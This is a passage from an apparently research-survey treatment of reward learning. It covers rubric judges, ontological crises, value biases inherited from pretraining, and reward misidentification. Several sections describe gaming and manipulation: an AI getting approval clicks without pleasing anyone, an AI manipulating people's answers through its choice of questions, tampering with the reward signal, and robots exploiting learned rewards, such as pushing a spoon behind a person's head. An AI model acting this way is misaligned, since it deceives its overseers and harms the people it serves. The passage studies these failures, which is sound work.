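| Rewrites the list with one prompt | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The scenarios were built around the three operations that FLEX performs, so its lead is not surprising. The low scores of the method that only adds features are more informative. A robot that learns to avoid the laptop, then the phone, then the tablet still has no feature that covers the next object. In a study where 12 people typed their own corrections, they also rated FLEX better at understanding what they meant than the method that only adds features (p = 0.006).

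Language is better at indicating what matters than how much it matters. When a person asks the robot to stay even further from the laptop, FLEX ignores the words "even further". *Masked IRL* (2025) also combines language with demonstrations because neither is enough on its own. The instruction "stay away", for example, doesn't specify whether the robot should avoid the laptop, the table or the person.

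The broader feature comes from the language model's common sense, and the FLEX researchers acknowledge that this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If the laptop had belonged to the user's late father, the feature should generalise to other keepsakes rather than to phones. The program that computes the feature is also limited to the robot's description of the scene, which may not record whose laptop it is.

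### Rubrics as lists of features

For chatbots, the features themselves can be sentences. A generative reward model is a language model that judges a response by writing out an assessment, instead of passing an embedding through a reward head. In 2025 and 2026 many such models worked from a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) defines a rubric for a prompt $x$ as a set of criteria $c_k$ with weights $w_k$. A language model, the judge, reads the prompt, the response $y$ and one criterion at a time, and returns a verdict $s_k(x,y)$ of 1 or 0. The usual reward is the sum of the points for the criteria met:

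$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y).$$

This is again a weighted sum of features, but a feature can now be anything a person can describe in a sentence, such as whether an answer cites the correct theorem. A written principle, such as "an assistant should admit when it is unsure", works as a criterion for many prompts.

A weighted sum can still give the same reward to responses that meet different criteria. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets only the first criterion gets the same reward as one that meets only the other two. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out that fixed weights also don't reflect how well a criterion distinguishes the responses being compared. They borrow a model from educational testing, in which a response of quality $q$ meets criterion $k$ with probability $\sigma(a_k(q - b_k))$. Here $b_k$ is the criterion's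 difficulty and $a_k$ is how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. They then use the pattern of criteria met and missed as evidence about $q$. On hard criteria in medicine and science, this gained 2.8 to 5.6 points over a standard training method. However, it assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, so it isn't designed for criteria that conflict.

A fixed rubric is also a fixed feature list. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a theorem by Gupta and colleagues that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, some true reward has zero correlation with the rubric's score. In the earlier example of blunt and tactful remarks, if all four combinations are equally common, any weighted sum of the two criteria gives matched and mismatched remarks the same average score. If people value only the match, that score has zero correlation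 with the true reward.

The survey presents this theorem as a reason to prefer rubrics to single scores, but the theorem also counts against any fixed rubric. It shows only that such a reward exists, and people's actual values may be nothing like that reward. The theorem does support writing new criteria for each prompt. In this example, adding the criterion that the remark suits what the listener asked for solves the problem. Criteria written in language are not limited to a fixed list in this sense, because people can add one without retraining the judge.

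Someone still has to think of the right criterion. According to the survey, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average in a test with 1,147 difficult pairs. The models' rubrics favoured surface features such as format and length, and neglected unstated requirements such as safety. A bad rubric can be worse than none. Carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%. Similarly, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) found that a judge trained to use rubrics did better without them. The rubrics were generated from the question alone, so they often missed the important differences between the responses.

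The judge also has to represent the concept that the words name. Suppose accuracy is one of the criteria in a rubric, but the judge can't check facts and treats long answers as careful ones. If the accurate answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs, as in the invented case at the start, the judge's verdicts will agree with people's 80% of the time. The criterion will look useful, though it actually measures length. Rewording it will not help, because the judge can't distinguish accuracy from length.

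The evidence suggests that judges often fall short in this way. The survey cites Wei and colleagues' finding that rubrics helped models that could reason about criteria, but not models with only basic pretraining. Other studies it covers found that verdicts shift when a criterion is reworded, and that judges may pass up to half of the failing outputs from their own model family. In legal tasks, rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.908 for direct comparisons. That gap could come from the judge or from the criteria. Either way, direct comparison picked up differences between responses that scoring against the criteria missed.

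### When the learner's own features change

So far, the person has supplied the new feature and then data for it. A capable learner may also revise its features on its own as it finds better ways to describe the world, but its reward may still refer to the old features.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of states and objects in terms of which an agent models its environment. In one of his examples, an agent has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The goal no longer has a settled meaning, although nothing in the room has changed.

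His proposal is to translate each new state into old ones. Let $m(o\mid s)$ be the probability that the new state $s$ corresponds to the old state $o$. The new utility is then the average of the old one:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_o m(o\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(o).$$

To find $m$, he looks for translations in both directions that let each model simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as using the new model directly.

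He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five positions. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search matched each new end to the same old end, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

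de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also has a limit that no faster computer would remove. Two new states that translate into the same old state get the same utility, just as two inputs with the same features get the same reward. Suppose the restaurant learner, which knew only food quality, develops a model that includes how the kitchen treats its staff. If each restaurant translates into the old state with the same food quality, the learner can now predict exactly what happens to the staff, but its reward is as indifferent to them as before.

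One could avoid translating the goal by defining it in terms of what the agent's sensors receive, since those signals stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world outside, and an agent could raise a reward signal by tampering with the signal itself.

*Reward splintering for AI design* treats a label that people use, such as "happiness", as a name for a bundle of features that normally occur together, including a feeling of well-being, smiles and saying that one is happy. When these features stop occurring together, someone has to decide which of them the word should refer to, because the structure of the model doesn't determine the answer. The post's example is people who can't form new memories. If we decide that they are not truly happy, an AI with the goal of making people happy may sacrifice their happiness to other ends.

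In its main example, an AI gets a reward whenever someone clicks a button to say they were happy with a conversation. Later it develops a feature for smiling, and finds that smiling and clicking almost always occurred together in the training data. The reward could have been for either. This makes little difference until one happens without the other, for instance because a smiling person leaves without filling in the survey or a bored one clicks at random. The AI may also cause this itself by finding a way to get clicks without pleasing anyone.

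The post proposes a test for this. The AI lists the simple rewards that fit its data and compares how much reward it could get by pursuing each one separately with how much it could get by pursuing them all at once. Suppose one policy gets a click every time but no smiles, another gets a smile every time but no clicks, and a third gets each of them 80% of the time. Each reward can reach 1 when pursued separately, but an equal mixture of the two rewards can reach only 0.8, so the gap is 0.2. Without the third policy, the gap would be 0.5. When the gap passes some threshold, the AI should stop treating the rewards as interchangeable.

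The AI can then act conservatively, for example by scoring each policy by the candidate reward on which it does worst. The three policies score 0, 0 and 0.8, so the AI chooses the third. This protects everything that at least one candidate reward includes. But if people also care whether the AI told them the truth, and no candidate reward includes honesty, the rule doesn't protect it.

The AI can also ask people which reward they meant, ideally by asking about cases where the candidate rewards disagree. According to the post, this works until the AI can predict how its choice of question will affect the answer. From then on, it can choose its own reward by choosing what to ask. The post suggests training it on examples of manipulative and honest questions so that it favors the honest ones. But "manipulative" is also a label for a bundle of features, and a sufficiently capable AI could find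 questions that lead people to a particular answer without matching any of the manipulative examples.

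## What do pretrained embeddings give a reward model, and what do they bias?

A reward model built on a language model starts with thousands of features that nobody chose. Pretraining produced them because they helped predict text, and much of that text is about what people want and think is right. The features a reward needs may therefore already be there, in which case reward training only has to pick them out.

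Wentworth (2020) makes this hopeful case in *Alignment By Default*. He starts with a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values somewhere, but nobody could find them. For a reward to use a concept, the model has to represent it simply, for example as one direction in its embedding. Networks trained on prediction do represent many complicated things this way, such as trees. Wentworth argues that this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of the information about something that still matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no detectable difference at a distance, so a network with limited capacity does better to keep only the summary.

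He expects "human" to be a natural abstraction too, and a summary of humans to include their values, much as a summary of a tree includes its branching pattern. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained on prediction ends up with a simple representation of human values.

The reward then has to use that representation. Comparisons are only a proxy for what people value, and a learner could fit them better by modelling the people who made them, including their mistakes. Wentworth hopes for data good enough to favour the concept of values but too noisy for the learner to pick up the labellers' habits, and he admits that such data may not exist. He gives this step a 10–20% chance if the representation is there, and the whole path about 10%. His optimism is mostly that pretraining will avoid misspecification by supplying the features. He is much less confident that training will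 choose the right reward among those that fit.

*The Pointers Problem*, which Wentworth published later the same year, gives a reason to doubt the first step as well. People care about things that they infer but never observe. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to have lived happily, yet never find out. In a simple model, a person's utility $u(Z)$ depends on latent variables $Z$, the unobserved quantities in that person's own picture of the world, but their choices depend only on their estimate of that utility, $\mathbb{E}[u(Z)]$.

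A learner that sees only people's choices can easily confuse what they care about with the evidence they see of it. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. If a genocide is taking place in one world but few pictures show it, people will rank that world too high. The AI may conclude that they mainly object to seeing mass graves in the news.

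Some latent variables may also correspond to nothing outside the person's mind. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, an accurate model of the world has no variable for it, and a learner that adopts the person's own model will make bad predictions. This is de Blanc's problem of translating a goal from one description of the world to another, here from a person's to a machine's.

The two posts are compatible. Wentworth accepts that some latent variables, such as trees, match patterns that even an alien could recognise, so the question is how many of the things people value are like trees and how many are like ghosts. Unlike a physical simulation, a language model can have a feature for ghosts whether or not they exist, because it learns from what people write, and people write about ghosts. But the feature depends on what the text describes, so a reply claiming that the stranger is happy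 may produce the same feature value whether or not the claim is true.

### Do human-like features make values easier to learn?

If pretrained features help with learning values, features that resemble people's own should help more. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* by changing the features and keeping the learning method the same.

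Their learner receives a table of similarities between actions instead of a list of features. This loses nothing for a large class of learners, whose predictions depend on the features only through the products $k(x,y) = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$. The learner predicts the value of a new action from the known values of similar ones. Suppose a person has scored two thefts at −30 and −20, where 0 is neutral, and that the two have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and 1 to themselves. If a third action has a similarity of $s$ to both, the learner predicts

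$$\hat{y} = \frac{s\,(-30-20)}{1+0.5}.$$

With $s = 0.6$, the prediction is −20. A learner whose features put $s$ at 0.3 predicts −10, and one whose features make the third action unrelated to theft predicts 0, meaning no harm. If the learner has $s$ right but puts the similarity between the two thefts at 0.2 instead of 0.5, it predicts −25. An error of 0.3 therefore changes the prediction less when it is in the similarity between two known actions than when it is in the similarity between a known action and a new one. Wynn and colleagues derive this pattern for larger sets of actions, under simplifying assumptions.

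For their main experiment, Wynn and colleagues took 50 short descriptions of actions from an existing ethics dataset, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a coffee. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were, which gave more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people scored the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty, fairness and loyalty, with 20 people for each quality. The learner's similarities came from 20 language models. The researchers compared the descriptions' embeddings for 16 of the models and asked the other four, all versions of GPT, to rate each pair.

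Each model's human-likeness was measured by the rank correlation between its similarities and people's, from 0.06 for two of the older or more specialised models to 0.40 for GPT-4. The learner then spent 1,000 steps on 25 of the actions. At each step it chose from a random selection and received a noisy version of the human score. It then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

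Learners with more human-like similarities between actions chose better among the new ones. For morality, the rank correlation between a model's resemblance to people and the average score of its chosen actions was 0.63. As the theory predicts, the correlation rose to 0.77 when Wynn and colleagues counted only similarities between old and new actions. With all similarities counted, the correlation for eight of the other nine qualities ranged from 0.23 (how enjoyable an action is) to 0.61 (integrity). For the ninth, how difficult an action is, it was −0.24. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty varies too much from person to person for a shared set of similarities to capture it. If so, the same problem would arise for any value that depends on who holds it.

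A control experiment used similarities based only on the length of each description. On new actions, a learner with these similarities reached an average morality score of 51.6 and chose an immoral action about 438 times in 1,000. With the human similarities, it scored 71.3 and chose an immoral action about 18 times. In separate simulations, a learner with badly corrupted similarities did worse than a standard method that ignored similarity.

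Twenty models are a small sample, and the more human-like ones may have had other advantages. Wynn and colleagues partly addressed this worry with a further experiment, in which they gradually moved each model's similarities towards the human ones. The learner's performance improved for every model. But all the actions concerned justice, the participants were English speakers in the United States, and averaging their ratings removed their disagreements. The study also provides little evidence about current chatbots. When nine language models played the game directly, most took less than one immoral action on average, and the correlation with mean reward was only 0.1.

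A correlation of 0.40 at best may understate what a reward model can get from its embedding, so it may be weaker evidence against the hopeful case than it seems. Comparing whole embeddings counts every direction, including those for topic and style. A reward head can put nearly all its weight on a few directions, so the existence of directions for the relevant concepts matters more than the overall correlation.

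### Value concepts in pretrained models

Researchers look for such directions with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to detect a concept from a network's embeddings. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on small open models that had not been trained on human preferences. Each probe separated sentences about one moral concern, such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal, from matched neutral sentences. The six concerns come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral judgement into several partly independent concerns.

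The directions found by the six probes had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. The cosines would have been close to 1 if the models had a single feature for "this is about morality", and near 0 if the concerns were unrelated. Probes for a comparable set of non-moral concepts averaged 0.013. The models therefore represented the concerns as distinct but related, and this pattern appeared early in pretraining. Part of the shared component might reflect emotional intensity instead of morality, which the comparison did not rule out.

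The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of these groups, and the most consistent pairing, care with sanctity, joins a concern from each. This is weak evidence against the theory's structure because there are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, so even a perfect match could not have reached the usual threshold for significance.

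In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To find the direction for a concern, they averaged a model's activations (its internal vectors) over scenarios about that concern and subtracted the average over other scenarios. The directions separated Reddit posts in ways that agreed with human labels, and this structure was already present after pretraining. When the researchers added a direction to a model's activations, its moral judgements shifted as predicted, so the models use this information, which a probe alone cannot show.

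Concepts also need to carry over from general statements to particular cases. *BACH-V* (2026) trained probes on six open models using abstract descriptions of ten values, and found that the probes also detected those values in concrete events and decisions. This is encouraging for a reward model that has to apply general values to unlabelled situations.

However, a feature can detect the right topic without providing the right judgment. Reblitz-Richardson's probes distinguish a sentence about harm from one with no moral content. A reward also has to distinguish preventing harm from causing it, and determine what to do when two concerns conflict. Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on conflicts such as a nurse breaking protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The two concerns explained only a minority of the resulting direction, and the rest was specific to the conflict. Reblitz-Richardson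 interprets the direction as representing the tension between the concerns, but not which should take priority.

Models also appear to connect abstract concepts to different things than people do. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of properties that people and 21 language models produced when explaining abstract concepts. The best model's answers had an average correlation of about 0.38 with people's, while the estimated ceiling for agreement between people was about 0.97. Some models used each kind of property about as often as people did overall, but attached them to different concepts. This experiment measured what the models wrote, so their embeddings may contain information that their answers didn't show.

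On this evidence, the first half of the hopeful case looks roughly right for broad concepts such as care or loyalty, but it is less certain for the finer distinctions that particular judgements depend on. None of these studies trained a reward model, so they don't show whether training would select the right directions even when the embeddings contain them.

### What reward models inherit from their base models

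Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models trained on the same comparisons end up with different values when their base models differ. The comparisons alone therefore do not determine which features a reward uses.

They use exhaustive token search, which means giving a reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and having it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The results therefore don't depend on which answers a researcher thought of or a model happened to generate. In earlier work, members of the same group found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

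The new study covered ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Its 54 prompts varied slightly in wording, with half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To get from word scores to something closer to values, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "ability". Communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family".

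When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The effect size, Cohen's $d$, was 0.40 to 0.43. This is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread. If both groups of ranks were normally distributed with the same spread, a random rank from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

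The difference is larger among the top answers, which matter most when developers use the scores to train another model. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was wider for Gemma-based models. They averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The families also differed on a second word list, based on Moral Foundations Theory. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care clearly reversed on the negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the order stayed the same, so those differences may partly reflect a model's tendency to score those words highly in any context.

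### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Developers of the ten models used different data and methods, which might have caused the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore measured the probability that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assigned to agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The same split appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

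They also compared the language models as if one were the result of training the other on a reward. In the standard method, developers train a language model to get high rewards while penalising it for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Rearranging this for two existing models, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, gives the reward that would turn the first into the second:

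$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x).$$

The raw log ratio can be extreme for tokens that neither model is likely to produce. A token with probability $10^{-12}$ in one model and $10^{-15}$ in the other has a log ratio of 6.9, while a token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 has a log ratio of only 1.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models, which gives 0.44 for the second token and almost zero for the first.

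To check this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten. They then used it to score the change from the small Gemma model to the small Llama model on the prompt about the greatest thing ever. Out of about 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lower than everything except a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

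The first formula also shows how a bias can enter twice. Suppose a base model gives "freedom" three times the probability of "love", and a reward model built on it scores "freedom" one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, training raises the ratio from 3 to $3e \approx 8.2$. The penalty for moving away from the base model preserves the original factor of 3, and the reward model's higher score for "freedom" multiplies it by $e$.

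### How much preference data it takes

To see how training affects the bias, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same data and settings for both. The training data was either Skywork, a set of about 77,000 comparisons, or samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a larger collection. They repeated the token search after every 1,000 training steps.

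With the Skywork data, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and then stopped narrowing with more than half of the training left. As expected, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The amount of data mattered, while its source made little difference. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, which is more than the whole Skywork set.

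A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the other two remained after about 100,000 comparisons, and did not narrow at all during training on Skywork. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between two existing reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group had added a term to the loss to preserve the network's ability to generate text, which may have preserved the bias as well.

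More data brought the Llama-based and Gemma-based scores closer together, so these results show an inductive bias rather than an inability to express a value. The comparisons in these datasets are mostly about ordinary chatbot answers and contain little information about whether freedom is better than love, so the base model still affects the result.

In the Qwen result, the bias remained after training on the largest dataset that Christian and colleagues tried, but this doesn't show that the value is inexpressible either. They also used low-rank adaptation, which restricts how training can change the network, and training all the weights might have removed more of the bias.

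The evidence has two gaps that matter for anyone choosing a base model. First, the study compares reward models with one another but not with people's answers to the same prompts, so even models that come to agree may agree on the wrong balance. Second, the study relies on one-word answers. The paper notes that earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer responses, but the study didn't train chatbots on the different reward models to test how much of the difference carries into ordinary conversation.

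### Reading the reward from words or from embeddings

The formula for the reward that turns one language model into another also gives developers a way to do without a reward head. They can train a language model $\pi$ directly on comparisons, using the score

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. This is an implicit reward model, and one with a reward head is an explicit reward model. Razin and colleagues, who found that implicit models rely more on particular words, also worked out why. Their derivation holds the embeddings fixed and follows the effect of one training step.

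In an explicit model, a step of size $\eta$ on a comparison changes the weights of the head from $w$ to $w + \eta g\,(h^+ - h^-)$. Here $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and $g$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The score of any other response, with embedding $\bar h$, therefore changes by

$$\Delta r = \eta g\;\bar h\cdot(h^+ - h^-).$$

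When a training step changes the reward for a response, the response's words affect that change only through its embedding. Suppose people prefer the answer "yes" to "no". If the embedding places "sure" near "yes" and "never" near "no", a training step on this preference also raises the reward for "sure" above the reward for "never", although neither word was in the data.

An implicit model has a separate vector $u_v$ for each word $v$ in its vocabulary, and the word's probability is proportional to $e^{u_v\cdot h}$, where $h$ is the embedding of the text so far. For one-word answers, the difference between the rewards of "yes" and "no" is $\beta(u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})\cdot h$, plus a constant. Training on this comparison changes $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ but leaves the vectors for "sure" and "never" unchanged. The probabilities of "sure" and "never" can still change,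 because all probabilities must add up to 1, but they change by the same factor. Their rewards therefore start equal and stay equal, so the model does no better than chance at ranking them, however long it trains. Razin and colleagues prove this for every set of one-word answers that did not appear in training, whatever the structure of the embedding.

With longer answers, an implicit model can do worse than chance. For these answers, the change in reward is a sum over pairs of words, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each pair's coefficient is positive when the words match and can be negative when they differ. For example, if the model gives "yes" and "sure" probability 0.5 each in the same context, the coefficient is 0.5 for a match and −0.5 for a mismatch. Probabilities in a context sum to one, so raising the probability of one synonym can lower that of another.

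In a small experiment using four language models, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement to four that disagreed. Both kinds learned this preference perfectly on the original responses. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still preferred the agreeing response every time, but the implicit models did so only about 2% of the time.

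With realistic data and six language models, the differences were smaller and did not always favour the explicit models. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
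| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The theory explains why the explicit models did better on reworded responses, but not why the implicit models did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave that open. The last row is a reason for caution about the hopeful case, because after training on mathematics alone, both kinds of reward model judged chat and code at about chance, even though the base models had presumably learned a great deal about good conversation.

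An implicit model can also generate responses, but Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to learn to produce good answers before it can recognise them. Other researchers had suggested that requirement as a different possible explanation for the weakness of implicit models, because producing good answers is often harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues also trained both implicit and explicit models to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to its start. The implicit models recognised such routes in 99.3% of new cases, slightly more than the explicit ones, but generated no correct routes.

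The equation for explicit models also suggests how a reward model might inherit its base model's values, although Christian and colleagues say researchers still need to identify the mechanism. Let $d = h^+ - h^-$ be the difference between the representations of a helpful answer and an unhelpful one. In one base model, the dot product of $d$ with the embedding of "freedom" might be 0.6 and with that of "love" 0.4, while in another the two numbers are swapped. Training on the same comparison would then raise the reward for "freedom" more in the first reward model and for "love" more in the second, even though the comparison concerns neither.

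A comparison that sets the two words against each other works differently. If people prefer "love", one training step raises its score relative to that of "freedom" by

$$\eta g\,\|h_{\text{love}} - h_{\text{freedom}}\|^2,$$

which is positive in any base model that gives the words different embeddings. Comparisons aimed at a known bias might therefore correct it with far fewer than 100,000 pairs, though Christian and colleagues did not test this.

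## Why do reward models rely on the wrong features when the right ones are available?

A reward model can receive every feature it needs and still learn to reward something else. This is underdetermination rather than misspecification, because several rewards fit the comparisons about equally well and training settles on the wrong one. The base model can influence which reward is learned, as it did with "freedom" and "love", but small networks with no pretraining make the same kind of mistake.

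*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a simulated agent that carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a good sign that it has arrived. A learner that compares such recordings may therefore reward still water, which an agent can produce by stopping anywhere. In one version of the task, the standard method had an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues found that a method's performance depended mainly on how often its runs learned the spurious goal.

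A reward model can make the mistake of relying on the wrong feature only when that feature varies together with the right one in the training data. Testing won't reveal this mistake if the test data come from the same source. The mistake does harm when an optimiser creates situations that are rare in that source.

Suppose a robot is bringing a spoon to someone's mouth. Let $y$ be the spoon's position along a line through the head, with $y$ negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. The person wants the spoon close to the mouth, so the true reward is $-|y|$. In front of the face, $-|y| = y$, so a reward of $y$ ranks every pair of positions there correctly. If both positions are in front of the face in 98% of comparisons, this reward is right at least 98% of the time, both in training and on a test set from the same source. But $-|y|$ is highest at the mouth, while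 $y$ keeps rising past it, so a robot that maximises $y$ will push the spoon as far back as it can reach.

A network needs only two hidden units to compute $|y|$ from $y$, so it could easily have represented the right reward, but the data provided very little signal for learning it.

### High accuracy and bad behaviour

Reward models relied on the wrong features in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, the first systematic study of the problem. Tien, He and colleagues define reward misidentification as learning a reward that has a low test error but leads to poor behaviour when a policy optimises it. In one of their simulated tasks, Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In two others, Feeding and Itch Scratching, a robot arm feeds a person or scratches an itch on the person's arm.

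Each task has a known true reward, so a program could label the comparisons. The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random from 0% to 100% of the time to get trajectories of different quality. The 324 trajectories gave $324 \times 323/2 = 52{,}326$ pairs to compare. The researchers trained a small neural network to learn a reward from these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the learned reward. The test set contained 1,770 comparisons between 60 other trajectories.

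| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one. In Reacher, the bad policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4. The bad behaviour therefore came from the learned reward, not from the optimiser failing to find good behaviour.

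The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. The learned reward correctly ranked trajectories with a folded arm below those that reached the target. But speed was weakly correlated with reward in the training data, so the learned reward rose slightly with the arm's angular velocity. The policy spun the arm far faster than in the training data, so even a small weight on velocity outweighed the distance from the target.

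In Feeding, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned the signed distance, as in the spoon example, and the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In Itch Scratching, the learned reward put too much weight on the movements of two joints. The robot held its tool near the itch and turned the last section of its arm in circles.

More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with 52,326. In Reacher, success rose only from 4.0% to 10.0%. Not every task had the problem: for a simulated running robot, the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 comparisons or more. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input.

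### Why extra features can hurt

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied at the joints, but the network also received the joint angles, the angular velocities and the target's coordinates. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractors, the policy improved dramatically. Its performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors they left in, while test accuracy changed only slightly.

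Small weights on irrelevant features can have little effect on a reward model's test accuracy and still leave it open to exploitation. Suppose ten irrelevant features vary independently in the data, typically by 1, and training gives each a weight of 0.01 with a random sign. Together they typically change the predicted reward by about $0.01 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.03$, which is too little to reverse most comparisons. But an optimiser that can push each feature to 50, in whichever direction raises the predicted reward, gains $10 \times 0.01 \times 50 = 5$. The error on test data grows with the square root of the number of irrelevant features, while the gain from exploiting them grows in direct proportion to that number.

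This seems to contradict Milli and colleagues, who concluded that too many features are much safer than too few. Their robot kept receiving orders while it acted, so it could correct a wrong weight once the weight began to affect its behaviour. The robots here learned from a fixed set of comparisons and then optimised the learned reward without further feedback. The benefit of extra features probably depends on continued correction.

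Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the main problem was that the reward misused a relevant feature, the signed distance.

Using a larger network did not reliably fix the problem either. The researchers compared reward functions using EPIC distance, which measures how much two of them differ over a chosen set of situations and is zero when they are equivalent. In one comparison, a larger network's reward was closer to the true one than a smaller network's over the training situations (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it over the situations that the policies reached (0.707 against 0.598).

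Noisy labels had a similar effect. One simulated labeller chose between trajectories with Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better one, and mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Test accuracy stayed as high as with perfect labels, but the policy did far worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%, so a developer who picked the most accurate model would sometimes have picked a worse one.

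The effect of hidden features showed up in the training data, whereas the effects of noise and extra capacity showed up only after optimisation. When some of the relevant features were hidden from the feeding robot's reward model, its EPIC distance from the true reward over the training situations was 0.684, compared with 0.165 when every feature was visible. However, calculating this distance requires the true reward, so developers cannot use it to find out which problem they have.

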